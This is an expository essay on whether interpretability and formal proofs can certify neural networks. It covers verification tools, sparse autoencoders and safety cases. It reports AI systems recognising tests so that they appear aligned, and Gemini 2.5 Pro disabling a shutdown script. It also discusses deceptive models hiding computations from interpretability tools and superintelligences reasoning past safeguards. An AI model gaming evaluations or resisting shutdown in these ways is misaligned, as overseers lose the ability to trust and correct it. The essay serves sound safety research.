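The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once we know which of these two states every neuron is in, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input breaks the property. But 300 neurons with two states each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by letting some neurons violate the ReLU rule and then repairing the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into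 two cases, one for each state of a neuron, only after it has repaired that neuron five times. Each split narrows the range of values that other neurons can take, and splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled the state of all the rest.

Two properties about intruders directly ahead held for all 42 networks tested, and the proofs took about 8 hours in total for one and 3.5 hours for the other. A property about distant, slower intruders was much harder. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours, with 1.5 million case splits, and ran out of time on four more. Reluplex took 50 hours on one property of a single network and ran out of time on another. After 11 hours, it found an input that violated one of the ten properties. Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't strictly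 guarantee the results.

Reluplex certified these networks without any explanation of how they work. This is good evidence that a certificate doesn't require a full account of the model. It is weaker evidence that a short explanation is enough, because Reluplex used computation to make up for the missing explanation.

### Why a short property can need a long check

A faster program would not remove the difficulty altogether. Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Here a solution is an input that breaks the property. Running the network once confirms that an input breaks it, but no known method always finds such an input quickly when one exists.

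A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logic puzzle whose variables are each true (1) or false (0) and must satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". That clause fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and a single neuron can detect the failure:

ReLU(c − a − b) = 1 if the clause fails, and 0 otherwise

Similar neurons handle the other clauses. The network's inputs could also be fractions, so for each variable x we add the term x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network's output is the sum of all these terms, which is zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. The property "the output is always above zero" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and deciding whether such puzzles have solutions is NP-complete.

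The solution to a puzzle is a short proof that the puzzle is solvable, but an unsolvable puzzle may have no short proof that it is unsolvable. If every unsolvable puzzle had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the puzzle's size, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal, which most theorists doubt. So some networks probably have a property that can be stated in one line but has no short proof, however well somebody understands the network.

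This result is about the worst case, and ordinary training isn't designed to produce logic puzzles. Checking the aircraft networks required far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases, but some properties still took days to check, even with only 300 neurons per network. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 37,000 comparable neurons. Checking a language model will require some way to avoid most of the computation, and an explanation might provide one.

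### Making the check shorter

An explanation can help by identifying a condition inside the network that guarantees the result. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for such conditions in the pattern of neurons that are on (positive) or off (zero). Their toy example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons in its first layer, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). If the first neuron is on and the second is off, the scores for the network's two classes are

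y₁ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = −0.5(x₁ − x₂)

The first neuron is on only when x₁ − x₂ is positive, so the network always predicts class 1. The calculation doesn't use the second neuron's outgoing weights, so the proof would be the same whatever they were.

A pattern like this can break a long proof into two shorter ones. The first shows that every input in question produces the pattern, and the second shows that the pattern guarantees the right output. Gopinath and colleagues found candidate patterns by observing one of the aircraft networks on 384,221 inputs, then used Reluplex to check them. This cut the time for one proof from 31 minutes to 7. They also proved a property that Reluplex had timed out on after 12 hours. No single pattern covered that property, so they divided it into many cases and ran them in parallel, and the slowest took 2 hours and 10 minutes. The explanation behind the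 7-minute proof was not short, though, because they had to fix the states of 48 of the 50 neurons in a layer.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that computes from camera images where a car should go next. They wanted to show that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They left most of the network out of the proof and checked only whether any values in a layer near the output could lead to the forbidden steering. The earlier layers could then compute anything, provided that the values they passed on stayed within the range covered by the proof.

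The range was too wide to be useful when it included every value that the earlier layers could conceivably produce. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the values that occurred on training images from a stretch of German motorway, and proposed a monitor that raises a warning whenever a value falls outside the recorded range. The proof therefore holds only while the monitor raises no warning. They proved that the network wouldn't steer far left on a right-hand bend, but they couldn't prove that it wouldn't steer straight ahead. They suspected a flaw in the network itself.

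In terms of the remainder inequality, this bounds what the unexplained layers can do. It checks what the early layers pass on instead of proving a theorem about them, and the certificate does not cover the car's behaviour after a warning.

A third approach proves the property for a smaller network built from the original. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merged neurons that behave similarly and tracked the largest error this could cause. The smaller network produces a range for each score, and the original network's score always lies within that range. In a simplified example, the original scores for two classes were in the ranges 15–22 and 46–55. Merging widened these to 12–28 and 31–59, which still didn't overlap, so the second class had to score higher in the original network too.

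With fewer of the inputs held fixed, the merged network's ranges were 4–28 and 17–59, which overlap, so the result was inconclusive. When this happens, the algorithm searches for a counterexample and tests it on the original network. If the original handles it correctly, the merging was too coarse, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the example, separating one neuron from the other two gave ranges of 8–22 and 37–55, which was enough for a proof because they don't overlap.

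Bassan and colleagues used this to find sets of pixels that guarantee a network's classification of an image, even when the other pixels vary within set limits. Their method cut computing time by 36 to 56% on three standard image collections. The average time per image for the hardest collection, which contains traffic signs, fell from about 6.5 hours to just under 3.

These methods show that a partial understanding of a network can reduce the computation a proof needs. But the measured reductions ranged from a factor of about 1.6 to about 4.4, on networks that are tiny by the standards of language models.

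### How far this reaches for language models

Recent work has applied similar methods to attention heads, the components of a transformer language model that determine how much each token draws on the others. Researchers usually describe what a head does after observing it on particular inputs, so the description may not hold for slightly different ones. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a head keeps giving the most attention to the same token when the input changes a little.

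Their method uses the fact that a head's attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose that the weights on three tokens must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, so the second is at most 0.3 and the first is always the largest. The short-explanation view depends on steps like this, where one simple fact about the architecture turns a useless bound into a useful one.

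Zhang and colleagues tested BERT-tiny and two sizes of GPT-2. They slightly varied every coordinate of each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, with changes of up to 0.001, they certified 70% of the cases they tried. They found counterexamples in enough of the other cases that no method could have certified more than 73%. In the second layer they certified 48%, with an upper bound of 78%. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified 41%, with an upper bound of 91%. The changes there were half as large, and each example took about 45 minutes of computing.

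The certificates also differed for two heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had labelled as detectors of repeated tokens. With changes of up to 0.0005, one head kept its focus on all 60 test prompts, while the other did so on only one prompt. At 0.002, neither head passed on any prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to the model's output. For changes of up to 0.002, they certified GPT-2's next token in 45 of 50 cases against the 20 most likely candidates, but in only 20 of 50 against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

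The certified ranges are extremely small. By the researchers' calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so a certified range of that size around a sentence contains no other sentence. The researchers list changes of actual tokens as outside their scope. Beyond the first layer, their reported figures also rely on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 trials. They also have a fully proven bound, but it is looser.

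Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, considered rewordings that a real user might make. They studied interpretable replacement networks, which imitate part of a language model using features that people can read. One common type, the sparse autoencoder, rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features chosen from a very long list. An inspector who relies on a replacement needs to know that it still matches the model on inputs she hasn't tried.

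Ladner and Althoff tested replacements for five models from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with up to about 2 billion parameters. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change in wording, and measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. When they swapped one word for a synonym, the overlap averaged between 37% and 79% across layers, depending on the model and the type of replacement. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 13% and 54%. In one example, the most active features for a request about cultivating a pathogen concerned pathogens. After a slight rewording, they concerned workplace culture, and an inspector reading them would have let the request through.

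They then used a verifier to bound the largest difference between the replacement and the model over a region of activations around a sentence and its rewordings. The differences were substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and tended to be larger in later ones. Retraining a sparse autoencoder using the verifier's bound cut the proven difference by about 90%. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive rewording. Part of the problem may be GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token after 21% of the single-synonym changes.

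So far these proofs cover one layer at a time. The verifier can't follow a region of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from observed activations. Joining the layers into one proof would require each layer's output region to fit inside the next layer's input region. For the layer of GPT-2 they retrained, the regions were still about five times too small. They also point out that a replacement can match the model closely and still lack a feature for something unsafe, in which case the inspector would never see it.

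The largest model in this group of studies is Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, but the claim about it is much weaker. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the activations in one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and used the altered model to bound the original's average loss. Loss here measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Apart from an allowance for the limited number of samples, the bound is

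average loss ≤ loss of the altered model + change in loss due to the reconstruction + 17 × share of texts that need an unlisted feature

The listed features are those that appeared in an earlier batch of text. For Llama, the largest possible difference in loss is roughly 17 bits. With 5,008 samples of web text and an autoencoder near the end of the model, the bound was 8.2 bits per token, compared with a measured loss of 5.3 and a loss of 17.0 from guessing uniformly among all tokens. A stricter version, which allows for every possible feature list of the same size, gave a bound of 16.5, only slightly better than guessing. GPT-2 small passed the stricter test with about 2,000 samples, and Gemma-2B with about 3,000.

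The method failed in earlier layers. At layer 4 of Llama, the three terms were 15.7, 10.4 and 0.2 bits, a total of 26.3, so no number of samples could bring the bound below 17. At layer 30, the total was 7.2.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that an ordinary statistical test gives a tighter bound on the original model's loss. They ask whether the autoencoder preserves enough of the model's behaviour to support a bound at all. For safety, the larger problem is that the certificate bounds only the average loss. A model that misbehaves on one text in a billion would have almost exactly the same average loss as one that never misbehaves.

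### Small neighbourhoods of inputs

One objection to the short-explanation view is that its certificates cover only small neighbourhoods of inputs, but a language model must be safe on whatever its users type. The results for GPT-2 make this objection look very strong.

The approach isn't limited to small neighbourhoods. The properties of the aircraft networks covered whole classes of encounters. Zhang and colleagues also tried a region spanning five paraphrases of a sentence. It was up to 3,500 times wider than their usual range, and they could still certify some of the behaviour of heads in BERT-tiny. But larger regions generally take more computation to check or give weaker results. Katz and colleagues attribute one of their timeouts partly to a large input region.

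Cheng and colleagues' monitor may provide a better reply, because it defines the region by what happens inside the network. When the model that misbehaves only in 2032 reads its first genuine newspaper from that year, the monitor raises a warning if the values in the monitored layer leave the recorded range. If they stay within it, the proof already covers them, even though no tester ever saw such a newspaper.

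It is hard to find a range narrow enough for the proof to work and wide enough to avoid constant false alarms. Recording each neuron's highest and lowest value was often too crude even for the Audi network, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. Nobody in these studies has found a suitable range for a language model, whose inputs vary much more than pictures of a motorway.

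### Properties without a formal statement

The other objection is that the most worrying properties can't be defined precisely enough for a computer to evaluate, as a proof requires. Whether a model deceives, for example, depends on what it represents as true and on its goals, and neither is part of its input or output.

One reply is to use a proxy, as Cheng and colleagues did. Nobody can define "the road bends to the right" as a condition on millions of pixels, so they trained a small classifier to recognise it from the network's activations. They then tried to prove that whenever the classifier detects a right-hand bend, the network doesn't steer far left. ARC's catastrophe detector is a similar proxy that works on outputs, and a deception probe could be one that works on activations.

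The proof then depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose 10% of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses 1% of those. Then 0.1% of all images, or 1,000 in every million, are right-hand bends that the proof doesn't cover. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the result as a statistical guarantee unless the classifier is perfect. The misses would matter more in a deceptive model, where they might be concentrated in the cases that the inspector cares about.

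Using a proxy is also somewhat at odds with checking only the last few layers. Cheng and colleagues tried to train a classifier on layers near the output to detect traffic in adjacent lanes, and it did little better than chance. They suggest that the network had already discarded this information because it didn't need it to choose a direction. The relevant concept may therefore be hardest to find in the layers where a proof is easiest.

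The other reply is to certify narrower properties. Katz and colleagues checked ten specific statements about when the system should give which advice, rather than trying to formalise "avoids collisions". Even these were difficult to get right. One was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. It was false for 35 networks, but further review found their behaviour acceptable, so the property was wrong. Gopinath and colleagues later had to correct their published definitions of the three properties they had tested. These errors occurred even though the systems have only five numerical inputs and experts had studied them closely.

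For a language model that can use software tools, a narrow property might be "never requests a payment above $1,000 unless the input contains an approval code". This is precise enough to prove, at least in principle, but a simple program between the model and the payment system could enforce the same rule without any knowledge of the model's internals. Short explanations would be most useful for properties that are precise but impractical to check on every output, such as those that depend on a slow detector. It is unclear how many of the behaviours people fear can be expressed as such properties.

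## The view that explanations can support a safety case but not certify a model

Some researchers expect that no explanation, short or complete, will ever certify a large model, but they would still use explanations as evidence. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to believe that looking inside models was the only realistic way to make safeguards on powerful AI highly reliable. The argument was that a deceptive model can give its testers the answers they want, but faking its internal processes would be much harder.

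Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into doing what it should refuse to do. At present, developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. He doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards for a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. By "highly reliable" he tentatively means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

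### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, than to show that it isn't. Finding one deceptive circuit would be enough to show misalignment. To rule it out, an inspector has to know that she hasn't missed one, and Nanda asks whether that would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. The inspector can't score her explanation against the true account of what happens inside the model, because nobody knows that account.

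He also thinks that models contain clean, understandable structure and a huge, messy tail of special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part. If he is right, the short-explanation view is much more plausible, because the remainder would be mostly clutter. But he says he can't be sure, and clutter can still add up to more than the margin in the remainder inequality.

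The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives a small example of what an inspector might miss. In an image-recognition network, an early neuron that detects curves feeds a later one that does the same. A formal guarantee about the later neuron requires proof that no other neuron detects the same curves and cancels the signal. Researchers commonly assume that no such neuron exists. That assumption seems acceptable when the explanation is used as evidence, but certifying the model would require proving it.

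In the discussion below Nanda's post, one reader suggested that if you understand 99.9% of a model, you could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain a deceptive circuit, which would make the remainder r(x) zero. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for no more than about 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models that they address. Nanda added that the "understood" part might still contain things people had missed, such as features that don't quite mean what people think they mean. He also worried about what might emerge when many pieces that make sense individually are combined. His main concern, though, was whether anyone could understand 99.9% of a model.

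His team's turn away from complete reverse-engineering reflects the same doubt. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no signs of going away. When researchers switch off one component, others often compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the first one did. Modern systems also work through long chains of randomly sampled text and calls to software tools, a process much more complicated than a single pass through the network.

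The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that reduced the reconstruction error. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody could say what a smaller error implied or how small it had to be. Anyone trying to bound a remainder has the same problem, because a lower average error doesn't give a value for d.

The researchers now prefer to measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a real safety goal. They had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar kinds of input, but in one of these tasks it mostly didn't. They still regard full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several.

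### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field has misjudged the nature of neural networks. They describe large models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections and the whole has properties that no small group of parts has. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking each molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

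The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of about a billion. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably have been orders of magnitude smaller.

This is a good argument against a readable compression of a model's full behaviour, but a much weaker one against a short explanation of one property, as the example of the stored-answers model showed.

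The argument about exceptions is harder for defenders of short explanations to answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers. A summary leaves these cases out, and they are often where the risks are.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results from the field. Saliency maps are images that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a network's decision. Some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values, so they can't have been showing what it had learned. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components responsible for one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

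This record ends in May 2025, before the more encouraging neuron audits of autumn 2026. It still gives anyone writing a safety case reason for caution, because several of these explanations looked convincing until somebody tested them in a new setting.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, finding patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them. They report using such methods to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. But I see no reason their own objection about exceptions wouldn't apply here too, since methods that ignore low-level detail can give only probabilities about what a model will do.

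### Proofs about symbols

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises a different objection, which would apply even to a fully understood network. A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as reliable as the description of the world it is based on. He argues that nobody has a detailed and accurate enough description for many of the threats people most want to rule out.

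Someone might prove that a model never sends a certain sequence to a DNA-synthesis machine, but no analysis of the weights will show whether some other sequence would produce a dangerous virus, because that depends on biology. Dickson's argument doesn't rule out narrow certificates such as "never outputs X", but it limits how much safety anyone can infer from them.

### How a safety case combines imperfect evidence

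A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not sabotage its developer's work when used in this way". It divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. One might be that the model behaves well in tests, and another that a monitor would notice if it behaved differently after release. It also has to include an argument that the combined evidence is enough to support the main claim.

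In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda called for "a portfolio of different things" that each add some confidence. He compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Whether the holes line up matters enormously. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous cases, then

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checks each miss 10% of problems and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of problems (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss the same problems, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. In between, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the misses, so a correlation of 0.1 raises it from 1% to 1.9%.

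Three independent checks that each miss 10% of dangerous cases would together miss 0.1%, which happens to match Nanda's rough standard of 99.9%. But if 1% of dangerous cases get past every check for some shared reason, five checks that each miss 10% overall will together miss slightly more than 1%, while five independent ones would miss only 0.001%.

Showing that checks are independent enough takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the checks together miss at most 0.1% of dangerous cases, a developer has to test them on about 3,000 known dangerous cases and catch every one, by the rule of three. No developer has thousands of natural examples of a model secretly working against its developer. Researchers can build artificial examples, but these may be easier to catch.

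This is also why Nanda thinks interpretability is worth including even if it is less accurate than other methods. A second check that misses 40% of cases would cut a 10% miss rate to 4% if its failures were independent of the first check's, while repeating the first check would leave it at 10%.

Nanda suggests using probes as a first layer because they take little compute, and running a heavier check, such as a second language model that reads the first one's written reasoning, only when a probe fires. The second check then never runs on anything the probe misses. If the two checks are independent and each misses 10%, the system catches 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and misses 19%. To cut the miss rate to 1%, the developer has to run both checks on everything. She can instead set the probe to fire very readily, so that it misses little and the second check mostly filters out false alarms.

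### What developers have done with internal evidence

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Roger Grosse of Anthropic outlined three hypothetical arguments that a future, more capable model would not commit sabotage. One relied on mechanistic interpretability, another on AI control, which is meant to prevent harm even if the model attempts it, and the third on the incentives that training gives a model. These were possible components of a safety case, and none certified an actual model.

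Anthropic used internal evidence when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in 2025. According to Google DeepMind's team, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that tracked its awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction as the model ran (a technique called steering), the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

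The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet. They knew which direction to steer it and relied on a behavioural test for the rest. Both the 0% and the 8% measure what the model did, so interpretability corrected the behavioural test but did not replace it.

The 8% figure is also uncertain. Steering only partly solved the problem, so the true rate could be higher. Steering can also have side effects, and Google DeepMind's team considers it a core difficulty to show that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test.

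Developers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems. They read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This explanation is useful, but it covers one behaviour in one setting and would be modest evidence in a safety case.

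No developer or regulator appears to have accepted a mechanistic explanation as sufficient on its own. Barez and colleagues say it remains unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for dealing with the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle poorly.

### When the layers fail together

The Sonnet audit is also the best argument against relying on layers of evidence. A whole set of tests became misleading because the model could recognise them. Reviewers who counted each test as separate evidence in a safety case would have grown more confident while the evidence was getting worse.

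People who want the whole model accounted for see this as the 2032 problem again. A commenter on Nanda's post pointed out that tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that passes them all. Internal evidence could help, but Nanda accepts that a clever model might learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools can't read them.

Another reply argued that internal evidence may still be more reliable than outputs. Companies work hard to make a model's answers sound friendly, and this pressure affects its activations much less. That is a good reason to include probes in a safety case, though it would weaken if developers began training models to pass the probes.

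People who favour short explanations can reply that a proof covering every input holds whether or not the model recognises a test. Even a narrow proof would add a layer that doesn't share the other layers' main weakness. AI control research already relies on a similar idea, since it mostly depends on claims that a model can't do something. Nanda's doubts are mainly about ruling out deception, which is much harder to state precisely, so they are compatible with proofs of this kind.

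A more capable model may also get around safeguards in ways that nobody designed a test for. One reader compared safeguards to extra pieces in chess, saying he could beat Stockfish, a superhuman chess program, if it started without its queen. Nanda replied that Stockfish learned ordinary chess, whereas a superintelligence would know about the safeguards and could reason about how to get past them. Other readers mentioned a version of the program Leela that was trained to play without its queen. Its rating is reportedly 2000 to 2700 depending on the time limits, and the upper end of that range is grandmaster strength. The advantage of an extra queen can therefore shrink a great deal when the opponent has trained to play without one.

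*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the pragmatic approach for a different reason. Researchers who keep only the methods that beat simple baselines on a task may end up with methods that score well but very little understanding. This would be a particular problem for a safety case, because it is hard to argue that two methods fail independently if nobody knows why either works.

Nanda said in the same interview that he no longer expects interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. As he sees it, people can refrain from building superintelligence, rely on earlier AI systems to find better methods, or deploy superintelligence without fully reliable safeguards. He expects layered checks to be most useful on those earlier systems, which could already be very dangerous but should be far easier to evaluate and control.

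## How proof length trades against strength in very small networks

Both sides of the dispute about length assume that understanding a network makes it easier to prove things about it. Gross and colleagues tested this by looking for compact proofs, which are formal proofs about a network that take much less computation to check than running the network on every input. They used networks so small that they could also check every possible input, which let them measure exactly how much strength each shorter proof lost.

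Each network received K whole numbers and had to output the largest. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers on this task, starting each from different random weights. The networks were attention-only, with one attention head and, unlike an ordinary transformer, no ReLU neurons. On average, they gave the right answer for 99.92% of sequences.

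### Checking every input

There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences of four numbers. The brute-force proof runs the network on all of them and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but each extra number in the sequence makes the proof at least 64 times longer. Four numbers was the longest sequence the researchers could feasibly check this way. With ten numbers there would be about 10¹⁸ sequences.

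If running the network on every sequence takes too much computation, the check can stop early. Jason Gross, who led the work, explained to Daniel Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) that running an accurate network on half of the sequences proves an accuracy of about 50%. So without any understanding of the network, proven accuracy rises in proportion to the computation used. An explanation helps to the extent that it proves a higher accuracy with the same computation.

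### How understanding shortens the proof

The attention head weights each number almost entirely by its size, and each step up in size multiplies the weight by about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually gets the highest score. A direct path from the last number to the output bypasses the head and adds a little noise.

Suppose a sequence contains 40 and three 39s. The 40 gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53.4% of the weight, and the 39s share the other 46.6%. Copying a number raises its score about 22 points above the others on average, so the score for 40 is only about 22 × (0.534 − 0.466), or 1.5 points, higher than the score for 39. The direct path contributes around 2.5 points, so a loose bound on its contributions is enough to make the proof fail for this sequence. If the other three numbers are 30s, the 40 gets virtually all the weight and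 its score is about 22 points higher than theirs.

The first shortcut relies only on the fact that the network finds its answer by attending to one number. Attention takes an average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't cause more error than repeated copies of the worst one. For the sequence 12, 50, 31, 20, the proof checks simpler versions that keep the 50 and the final 20 and contain at most one other value, such as 31, 50, 31, 20. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original.

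Only the largest number, the last number and one other are left to vary. They have at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations, with a few cases for each. The researchers call this proof cubic because its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It grows only with the square of the number of inputs in the sequence, so going from four numbers to ten would make it about six times longer, while the brute-force proof would become more than 64⁶ times longer.

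The sub-cubic proofs never consider three numbers together. For the direct path, for example, they use the most damaging contribution that any last number could make, rather than checking each pairing of a last number with a largest number. They also group all numbers well below the largest and use the worst case for the whole group. This takes less computation, but it can combine worst cases that never occur in the same sequence.

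Knowing what each part of the network varies with can recover some of the loss. Suppose one part contributes 0 or 10 points depending on the largest number. A second part contributes about 10 when the first contributes 0, and about 0 when the first contributes 10, but it also varies by up to a point either way with something else. The true minimum of the sum is 9. If we minimise the two parts separately, we get 0 + (−1) = −1. If we first move the second part's average for each largest number into the first part, the first part is always 10 and the second is at least −1, so we get the correct minimum of 9. The researchers call this the mean+diff trick. It raised the accuracy they could prove from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

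The most detailed piece of understanding concerns the 64 × 64 table of attention scores, which has one entry for each pairing of the last number with a number the head might attend to. The last number hardly affects the scores, so the table is approximately rank one, meaning that products of entries from two lists of 64 numbers nearly reproduce all 4,096 scores. The table's main pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The low-rank proofs use approximations like this for the attention scores (QK), the direct path (EU) or both.

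The table below gives the results for the main types of proof. The researchers tried 102 strategies, 100 of which were variants of the sub-cubic proof. The vocabulary size is v (64), the sequence length is k (4) and the network's width is d (32). The operation counts are the researchers' estimates, rounded to the nearest power of two, and the proven accuracies are averages over the 151 networks.

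| Proof | How the cost grows | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Low-rank EU | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 2¹³ |
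| Low-rank QK and EU | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic QK | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |
| Quadratic QK and EU | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The step from brute force to the cubic proof is the best evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it. By the complexity formulas alone, the cubic proof takes about 33,000 (2¹⁵) times less computation than brute force, and the estimated operation counts make the difference larger. With 1/33,000 of the brute-force computation, someone who knew nothing about the network could check about 500 sequences and prove an accuracy of at least 0.003%, while the cubic proof guarantees at least 95.31%.

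After that, shortening the proof gives much worse returns. The sub-cubic proof takes about one-sixteenth the computation of the cubic one, but the accuracy it guarantees is 25 percentage points lower. The proofs below it in the table lose more accuracy and save almost no computation at this size. They would matter more for a larger network, where some of their terms grow more slowly, but they all still contain the term v²d because the researchers couldn't bound the copying step without multiplying out its matrices. The researchers attribute this partly to not understanding how the network does the copying.

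In the last column of the table, the researchers try to measure understanding by counting the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. A brute-force proof makes no such assumptions, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer. This correlation is unsurprising, because the researchers built the short proofs from their explanation of the network. Their failures are more informative, because the parts of the proof they couldn't shorten seemed to correspond to the parts of the network they didn't understand.

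### Why small errors ruin the shortest proofs

Structureless noise weakens the shortest proofs. The researchers use this term for small errors in an explanation that follow no known pattern, so a proof has to allow for the worst case. For instance, once they remove the main pattern from the attention scores, the remainder looks roughly random. Removing this remainder from the network doesn't seem to hurt performance, but a proof must still account for it because it isn't zero.

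The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Multiplying them out shows that the leftover part is small, but this takes time proportional to v²d. To avoid that, the researchers approximated the matrices separately and bounded how their errors could combine. The bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof was useless.

Each entry in the product of the four matrices is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If every term has size 1 and the signs are unrelated, the total is typically about √32,768, or 181. A proof that doesn't use any information about the signs has to allow for a total of 32,768, 181 times as much. Multiplying by another matrix of width 32 increases this ratio by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. In a network 4,096 wide, that factor would be 64, so even a very accurate explanation could give a useless bound after a few multiplications.

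Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why such errors do not accumulate. Overlap between features could be another source of such errors in larger networks.

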